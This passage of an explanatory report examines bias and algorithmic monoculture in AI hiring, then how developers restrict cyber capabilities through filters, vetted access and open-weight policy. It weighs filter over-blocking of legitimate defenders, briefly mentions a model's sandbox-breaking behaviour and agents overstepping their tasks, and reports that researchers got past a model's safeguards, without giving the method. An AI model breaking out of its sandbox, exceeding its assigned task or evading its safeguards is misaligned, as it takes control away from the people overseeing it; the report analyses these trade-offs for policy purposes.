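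The four candidates in the experiment were equally qualified, so participants could use the model's advice to break a tie without ever choosing a worse candidate. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about what reviewers do when the model recommends someone clearly less qualified. Most participants were also not experienced recruiters.

Reviewing decisions one at a time can miss bias. Every candidate the AI recommended was qualified, so no single recommendation was a mistake that a careful reviewer could catch. The bias appeared only across many recommendations. To find it, an employer has to compare many decisions or run paired tests on the model before using it.

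Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short because people cannot adequately identify and correct the bias. It still favors keeping people involved in these decisions, since they can be held accountable. One possible remedy is to have reviewers first take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. Taking the test made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but the evidence for this effect is weak.

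### Whether more capable models are less biased

Recent audits by Vohra and Ravikiran and by Ul Haq and colleagues detected no significant demographic gap in the latest general-purpose models they tested, which gives some reason for optimism. But some weaker models still disadvantage the groups that human employers have often disadvantaged. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small open-weight models, job adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" led to lower scores for female candidates. The adverts' job titles differed too, so the wording may not be the only cause.

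But bias has not simply declined as models improved. The early advantage for White and male applicants reversed in many models rather than shrinking towards zero. GLM-5.1, the newest model in Gao and colleagues' audit, favoured Black applicants by 1.60 points, a wider gap than in several older models.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and later brought some of them back toward it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the reversal better than capability alone does. If it is right, a developer could reintroduce a gap in the next release without making the model less capable.

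Developers can also reduce bias directly. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns that represent race and gender inside four open-weight models and set them to a neutral value. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every case. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A developer can make such a correction once for all its customers, but nobody can do the same for thousands of hiring managers.

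A biased model can still be fairer than the people it replaces. In an experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American companies, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names less often. Keita and colleagues report a gap of 2.1 percentage points, and Gao and colleagues cite 1.6 for comparisons within the same employer. Both figures are several times the largest gap within GPT-5.4-mini's confidence interval. The comparison is rough because that model approved 78% of profiles, and employers are usually far more selective.

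Whether a model makes hiring fairer also depends on who was deciding before. Without advice, participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment chose White and other candidates about equally often for high-status jobs, so biased recommendations made their decisions less fair. If an employer's staff already discriminate, a less biased model might make its hiring fairer. The employer could test this by adding paired applications to the real ones and comparing its staff's decisions with the model's.

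## What changes when many institutions use the same or similar models

An applicant rejected by one employer can normally try another, who may judge the same application differently. That second chance disappears if both employers use the same model and follow its advice. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) define an algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. They worry that it leads to systemic exclusion, in which every institution a person applies to rejects them.

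### The same number of mistakes, concentrated on fewer people

Suppose 1,024 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects half of them. The table compares employers who decide independently with employers who all follow one model.

| | Independent decisions | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Applicants rejected by all ten | 1 | 512 |
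| Applicants rejected by exactly five | 252 | 0 |
| Applicants rejected by none | 1 | 512 |

If ten employers each reject half of their applicants, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 1 in 1,024 when they decide independently and 1 in 2 when their decisions are identical. The average applicant gets five rejections either way, and an audit of any single employer would find the same error rate in both cases.

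If every rejection does equal harm, the formula for expected harm also gives the same total in both cases. But a rejection usually does more harm to someone who has no other offer, so identical decisions raise the average severity of a mistake.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or the shared algorithm. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

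In an invented example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those in the paper, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each such pair multiplies the ranking's likelihood by 0.5 for a recruiter and 0.46 for the algorithm, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate. It puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a recruiter. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

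| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 61.8, although they would have had 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters.

Two firms that share a hiring algorithm can make worse hires than two firms that each use their own recruiter, because the shared ranking gives the firm that chooses second no new information. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second recruiter might have spotted the mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with two recruiters.

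Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can happen no matter how accurate the recruiters are, as long as the rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings have different candidates at the top, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other ranking models don't, and in one of them sharing a ranking makes no difference.

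The loss may also be small, as in two of the paper's examples, where it is about 4% in one and far less in another with three firms. A much better algorithm removes the loss. In the example above, an algorithm that put the best candidate first 61% of the time would already leave both firms better off than their recruiters did.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one firms reach when they choose their sources freely, provided no hire has negative value. This limit still allows a loss of up to half the value of the best arrangement. It also depends on each source being more likely to rank two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If the rankings are systematically biased, the loss can be much greater.

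### One vendor and four million applications

In May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, to screen job applicants. The best evidence on the effects of shared screening comes from another vendor, pymetrics, which gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4.2 million applications. About 3.4 million people sent these applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

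Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. These classifiers were not language models, so the study is evidence about shared screening, not about how today's general-purpose models judge applicants.

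On average, the classifiers recommended against 41.8% of applications. The researchers count a negative recommendation as a rejection because each position attracted about 2,400 applications and employers could hardly read them all. The researchers don't know the employers' final decisions.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this headline figure is based on about 20 people, compared with more than 3,500 for the four-position figure.

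Some employers shared the same classifier, but few people applied to two employers that did. More often, a person's applications were linked because pymetrics stored their game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would have had that result used in every pymetrics application they made during that time.

The researchers compared these results with the earlier experiment, in which large American companies received about 83,000 invented applications. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was about what would be expected if employers decided independently. The researchers suggest that the higher rate at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

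That comparison probably overstates the effect. The experimenters had made their invented résumés about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ more, and even separate recruiters would all reject some who are clearly unsuited. Bommasani and colleagues did not have a measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how much of the extra rejection was deserved.

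The researchers could, however, test whether anyone was shut out of the whole market. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 classifiers, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Since people don't normally apply for 495 jobs, the researchers then drew positions at random from those that attracted similar applicants. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

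The study also found racial gaps in individual positions that were not visible in the vendor's overall figures. Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning that they failed the rule and the gap was statistically significant. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions, even though pymetrics aimed to remove such gaps from every classifier.

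These figures cover only the 40% of applicants who reported their race. They are a good reason to audit each position separately, but they don't prove that sharing a vendor caused the gaps, because a hundred separate vendors might have produced just as many.

### Whether different language models make different mistakes

Buying different models helps employers avoid a monoculture only if the models get different cases wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, where most questions had ten choices, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

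Models agreed more often in their errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, because any model that is good at a subject is more likely to choose a nearly right answer than other wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each of 20 employers used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been 75% if the employers had all used the same model, and 0.3% if their rankings had been unrelated. Some applicants may have been excluded because their résumés were a poor fit for all of the jobs.

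Later comparisons disagree about how alike models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models also deviated in similar ways across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90. But the two that deviated least, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other, which suggests that accurate models don't always share their mistakes.

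Better models could shut out more people while making fewer mistakes, if the mistakes that remain are mostly ones the models share. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes that growing capability removes the errors unique to one model faster than the errors that models share. Suppose ten employers use old models, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, independently of the others. All ten would reject only about one qualified applicant in 10 million. If new models wrongly reject only 2%, but always the same 2%, all ten would reject one in 50. Real models lie somewhere between these extremes, and the paper does not measure where.

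### What post-training does to agreement

Developers refine their models in similar ways, which may make the models more alike. *Monocultural Biases* tested this on ten open-weight models from different developers, each before and after this refinement (post-training). Each model received a job vacancy and two short applicant profiles and chose which applicant to call for an interview. The researchers varied the names and graduation dates and ran each choice 20 times. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

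Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. Ten independent coin tosses would exclude about 1%. Post-training also lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35.

Most of the overall rise came from post-trained models giving more weight to skills, degrees and experience, which made them agree more often about who was better qualified. Their biases also became more alike, but much less so. An employer would welcome better judgement of qualifications, so it would be wrong to treat the whole 17.3% as unfair. The gap between older and younger applicants is harder to defend, because the researchers compared the same profiles with different graduation dates.

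The 17.3% also does not measure unemployment, because every test had one winner and one loser, and a person who loses to one strong rival may beat the next. The models were small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and each had to fit on a single graphics processor. Larger models that read full résumés might agree more or less often.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about a shared algorithm shutting the same people out everywhere is mostly mistaken. Suppose 100 people want 90 jobs, each at a different employer. Ten people will be left without a job whether the employers share an algorithm or use 90 different ones. With a shared ranking, one employer hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on, so a candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another.

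This reply points to a weakness in the example of the ten employers. When they decided independently, 1,023 people got at least one acceptance, compared with 512 when they followed one model. If an acceptance means a job, the example includes 511 more jobs in the first case. Independent decisions can spread interviews among more people, but they cannot create vacancies, so the complaint must be about who is left out and why.

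Hedden and Raghavan show that sharing one algorithm can make it more or less likely that a whole social group is excluded, depending on which algorithms are available. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group will be excluded, while a mixture might exclude none. If no algorithm does this, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could, just as a candidate who comes second on every list gets no job if each employer has a different favourite. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

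The arithmetic is correct, and it limits what we can conclude from counts of rejections. Neither the pymetrics study nor the test of ten open models measured how many people ended up without work.

Even if total unemployment stays the same, it can fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose that 100 people compete for 90 one-year jobs, ten years in a row. They will spend a total of 100 years out of work. If all employers use one ranking that never changes, the same ten people will be out of work for the whole decade, whereas if the rankings change at random every year, each person will be out of work for one year on average. Ten years out of work probably harms a person far more than ten times as much as one year does.

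Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that a mixture of algorithms might also keep rejecting the same people. This is a fair reply where people can improve their record, but it is less convincing when someone has been out of work and has no recent performance to show. Updates can also be slow. For example, pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days.

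Ten recruiters may reject an applicant for ten different reasons, some of them good. If they all use the same model, and it marks down everyone who took two years off to care for a parent, that gap alone can lead all ten to reject the applicant, and a better cover letter won't help. The applicant sees only a series of rejections and can't tell that they share a cause.

The reply is weakest where places are not limited. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking could exclude more people in such cases, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Suppose that 3,000 clinics use the same model to sort messages, and it fails to recognise an unusual description of chest pain. No other patient gains a place from the mistake. A patient who writes to a second clinic gets the same wrong answer, so the monoculture increases the number of people who go without help.

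Even in hiring, the fixed total is an idealisation, because it assumes that everyone applies to every employer and that hiring runs smoothly. In practice, people apply to only a few jobs, and an employer that competes with its rivals for the same candidates may fail to fill a post.

### What diversity costs and when it helps

Using more varied models has a drawback if it means using worse ones. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer had one post to fill. Employers hired the best people when they used the newest model from each of five companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mixture of models. They did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model.

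Job seekers can also lose when firms use different models. When all firms shared one model, successful applicants tended to get several offers and ended up at employers they preferred. Using different models also favours people who have time to send many applications. When every firm used the same model, people who applied to 30 firms were about twice as likely to find a job as people who applied to one. They were about seven times as likely when the firms' rankings were unrelated.

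Institutions give up less by using different models when several models are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research that found such models for many tasks. An employer can then use a different model from its competitors without making worse hires, and some applicants rejected elsewhere get a second chance.

An institution can also consult several models and average their answers. The gain depends on how closely their errors are related. If N equally accurate models make errors that correlate at r, their average is as good as that of

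N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 among small models that estimated rough quantities. At that level, 30 models are worth only 1.65 independent ones, and adding more would never bring the figure above 1.7. If the correlation were 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, 30 would be worth 4.4.

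Buying models from different developers does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models gave the same wrong answer less often when their outputs suggested less similar origins, but the relationship was weak.

Employers could go further and pool all their information in one shared ranking. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, a pooled ranking selected the best candidates, separate rankings came close behind, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. Pooling might be impractical, because it would require collecting every employer's data or asking every hiring manager for an opinion. It would also give every employer the same ranking, so a person it underrates couldn't turn to an employer that ranks them differently.

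Separate algorithms can also be better at finding overlooked candidates, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. An algorithm that learns from past hires may never get the data to correct its underrating of people nobody has hired. If several algorithms learn separately, one of them is more likely to recommend such people. In the simulations, separate algorithms were better at discovering the best candidates than an ordinary shared one. A shared algorithm can compensate by occasionally recommending someone unproven, provided that employers will accept a slightly riskier choice.

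A clinic that wants a second opinion on which patient messages are urgent needs a source that is often right when its first model is wrong. It can test a second model by running both on a few hundred old messages whose outcomes it knows. If both miss the same urgent cases, paying for the second model adds little safety. A nurse who reads a sample of messages before seeing the model's answers may catch more of those cases.

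## Restricting dangerous uses without depriving defenders

When thousands of institutions use the same model, its developer can change what all of them can do by adjusting one filter. A stricter filter might stop the thief from getting help with the script that copies patients' records, but it might also stop the booking program's maker from finding the missing check.

### Why filters block so many legitimate requests

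Suppose people send a model a million requests, and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 |
| Answered | 50 | 979,020 |

The filter classifies 98% of all requests correctly, yet it blocks about 21 legitimate requests for each malicious one it blocks (19,980 ÷ 950). Legitimate requests are so common that 2% of them far outnumber all the malicious ones.

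Catching more attackers hardly changes this ratio. A filter that caught 99% of malicious requests but still blocked 2% of legitimate ones would stop about 20 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Blocking only 0.2% of legitimate requests would lower the ratio to about two, but that is hard when legitimate and malicious requests look alike, as requests to check a program for flaws usually do.

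Developers choose how strict a filter is, and stopping the last few attackers can mean blocking many more legitimate requests. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate ones. It stops 40 more malicious requests and 79,920 more legitimate ones, or about 2,000 for each extra malicious request. If each wrong block wastes five minutes, that adds up to about 167 hours of lost work per extra malicious request stopped. Losing that time is worthwhile if the malicious request would have led to the theft of every clinic's records, but not if the thief would have failed anyway or could have got the same answer from another model.

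When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it set the model's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and explains that the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even when the average is low, a few people may be blocked often. In the example, suppose that 4% of legitimate requests concern security and that all the wrongly blocked requests are among them. The filter then blocks half of these security requests (19,980 of 39,960), while a receptionist who drafts letters is never blocked.

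Developers can reduce the harm done by wrongly blocking a request. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, to answer instead, and tells the user about the switch.

They can also look at a whole account instead of one request. Anthropic now keeps the data that business customers send to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The filter blocks about 19 of an attacker's 20 malicious requests but, on average, fewer than one of a legitimate user's 20. But if it blocks 10 of a security researcher's 20 requests, she looks more like the attacker than like the receptionist.

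### Limiting the detail of an answer

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why the company changed this for GPT-5. Its earlier model o3 could answer one request in full and refuse another for the same information because the second sounded more suspicious. A developer can judge how much harm an answer would make possible more easily than it can infer a user's intent from a few sentences.

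Under the new method, a model can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer. During training, other models score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s), and the model's reward is

r = h × s

Here are invented scores for four answers to someone who asks how a visitor could read other patients' records in the booking program.

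| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that copies every record | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of that script | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An explanation of the missing check and how to add it | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most helpful answer that is still safe. OpenAI also changed its policy on requests about wrongdoing to consider whether an answer would make the harmful act materially easier, although the model should still refuse anyone who clearly states a harmful intent.

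The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 prompts drawn from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so these gains may not all come from the new method. A better test compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of answers from the model trained with the new method to be safe, compared with 87% from the model trained with the old one. They found the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second's in 30%. The new method did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity,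 though the researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on safe, informative answers that include explanations and alternatives.

This approach works best when a general answer is useful. A student, for example, doesn't need a laboratory procedure to learn how viruses spread. But if an answer about the booking program is too vague to help the thief, it won't help the program's maker either.

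OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the responses of three versions of GPT-5.5. When asked to demonstrate a published software flaw, the public version either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system runs the affected software. The version for vetted defenders wrote the demonstration but would not try it on a live website. A third version, for specialists with stronger verification, also produced a tool for doing so. Any of these requests might have come from an attacker, so the difference in responses depended on what OpenAI knew about the user.

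### Four ways to share a dangerous skill

Developers can restrict a skill by controlling when people get it, what they may ask, who they are or what product they use.

| Design | Example | How it limits misuse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Claude Mythos Preview | Attackers have to wait | Defenders outside the programme wait too |
| General release with safeguards | Claude Fable 5.2 | Filters block risky requests from everyone | Filters also block legitimate requests |
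| Vetted access | Claude Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's Daybreak | Fewer people can try | Applicants have to prove who they are and what they do |
| Access through a product | Claude Security | Users get a specific service | Users cannot adapt it to every task |

In the formula for misuse, A × q × d, safeguards on a public model lower the chance that an attempt succeeds (q), and vetting users lowers the number of people who can try (A). Giving defenders early access, as Project Glasswing was meant to do, also lowers q because they have time to fix flaws.

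Anthropic combines these designs by offering one underlying model under two names, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes.

Fable's filters block tasks such as exploit writing and most biology research, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

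In the earlier example, a 55% fall in blocks would leave about 9,400 per million requests. If the filter still caught 950 malicious requests, it would block about nine legitimate requests for each malicious one, down from 21. But we can't tell from the fall how many malicious requests the filter still catches, because even if it caught none, that would account for only 950 of the roughly 11,500 blocks that disappeared. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Robustness matters far more for security than the number of blocks.

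Some customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme. Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers can access it through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they get fixed. A code-scanning service is presumably harder to misuse for attacks than a model that accepts any request, although an attacker could still use the list of flaws it produces.

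OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) describes two levels of vetted access. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for tasks such as finding zero-days and developing exploits.

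OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced work of this kind. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Removing the filters in Daybreak Blue raised this to only 2.0%, because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous specialist model, which security researchers had complained about.

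A vetted account is valuable to thieves because whoever takes it over gains access to the restricted capabilities. OpenAI therefore checks identities, monitors use and requires legal statements from users. Since September 2026, it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys.

Vetting also makes the usual filters harder to justify. If vetting reduced the share of malicious requests from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the filter in the example would stop about 2,100 legitimate requests for each malicious one. But a malicious request that gets through could do more damage, because the model will help with almost anything.

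Vetting does not prevent an honest defender's agent from overstepping its task. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. It advises defenders to isolate their agents from production systems and the open internet, specify which systems the agents may access, and review risky actions before they happen.

### Who is left out and who decides

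Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from leading models. Results for Mythos 5.2 suggest that defenders who can't use the most capable models will find fewer flaws. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, rediscovered 81.3%. A defender limited to Opus 5.5 would have missed about 152 more flaws. The difference might be larger or smaller for flaws that nobody has found, since those in the test were already public.

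Large companies can usually apply for access more easily than small ones because they have security staff to describe the work and lawyers to sign the terms. The researcher who found the flaw in the booking program may have no employer to vouch for her. OpenAI approves individuals as well as organisations, whereas Anthropic invites organisations to apply.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that the need for approval and a large budget has widened the cybersecurity gap between rich and poor organisations. It also points out that customers depend on safeguards they do not operate, so a clinic's software supplier could lose a useful function if Anthropic adjusted a filter.

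OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. It also lets companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM build its cyber models into their own products and services. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), this should make the models' help available to organisations that already rely on those companies. A clinic could then benefit without applying, but only if it or the maker of its booking program can afford such a service.

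The developers make most of these decisions. They set the filters, choose the first partners and approve or reject applications. Patients suffer much of the harm if nobody finds the missing check, but they have no say in who gets the model.

Governments have some influence. OpenAI says it gave an earlier cyber model to the British and American government testing institutes to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. On 12 June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

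Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CyberScoop judged that the new limits would probably make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

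Anthropic says the technique revealed little that attackers could not get elsewhere. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. If these results are right, the technique added little risk, and the suspension took far more from defenders than from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in getting its models back online.

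The episode shows how a single decision can cut off everyone who depends on a model, including defenders abroad. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce". According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that it illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

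Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a common way to judge such findings. Their draft scores a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would let governments distinguish a minor gap from an emergency, but it would not settle who has the authority to withdraw a model.

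### How long a restriction buys time

Restrictions on closed models matter less once anyone can download an open-weight model that is just as capable. In 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber skill. Its tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. On AISI's hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the simulated company network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The puzzle comparison is more reliable because AISI has many puzzles and few simulated networks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made little effort to maximize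 their performance.

AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that still holds, a lag of four to seven months amounts to 0.9 to 1.5 doublings, so an open model could handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best closed model could. The open model may also cost much less. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek V4-Pro performed worse.

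The lag is an unreliable guide to when open models will catch up. If it had applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an equally capable open model would have appeared between August and November. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and AISI warns that its own results do not predict whether open models will match such advances as quickly.

The booking program's maker has four to seven months to get access to a capable model, find the missing check, write the fix and persuade 3,000 clinics to install it. A three-month wait for approval would use up at least three sevenths of that time before the search begins.

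### The case for open weights

Open-weight models have advantages for defenders. A clinic can run one on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. It can adapt the model to its work and pay only for the computing. Nobody can change or withdraw the model without its consent, so the June suspension would not have affected the clinic. A researcher rejected by a vetted programme can use an open model immediately.

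Open weights also let outsiders study a model directly. Karvonen and Marks needed this access for their work on reducing bias. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) adds that open release encourages competition and lets small organisations build on advanced models they could not afford to train.

The main drawback of an open model is that its developer cannot take it back. The developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies, block an abusive user or repair a weak safeguard in every copy. Users can also remove the safeguards that developers train into the model. AISI found that the safeguards of recent open models barely hindered its attack tests.

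A mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken delay. If a developer holds back a model's weights for six months and finds nothing dangerous, it can still publish them, though people who would have used the model lose those six months. But the developer can do almost nothing to stop criminals from using weights it has already published. This is a reason to test models before release and to delay release when a dangerous skill is new, but not to ban open models whose skills attackers already have.

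De Gregorio recommends restricting specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. Developers might publish most of a model and require approval for the parts that help with attacks. De Gregorio admits that this is technically challenging, and it would be especially hard if a model's cyber skill comes from its ordinary programming skill.

### How laws measure the stakes

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the idea that stakes depend on both capability and use. Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models.

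Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

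Developers of such models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. De Gregorio observes that the exemption for open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk. But some protections, such as those against theft, cannot work once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download.

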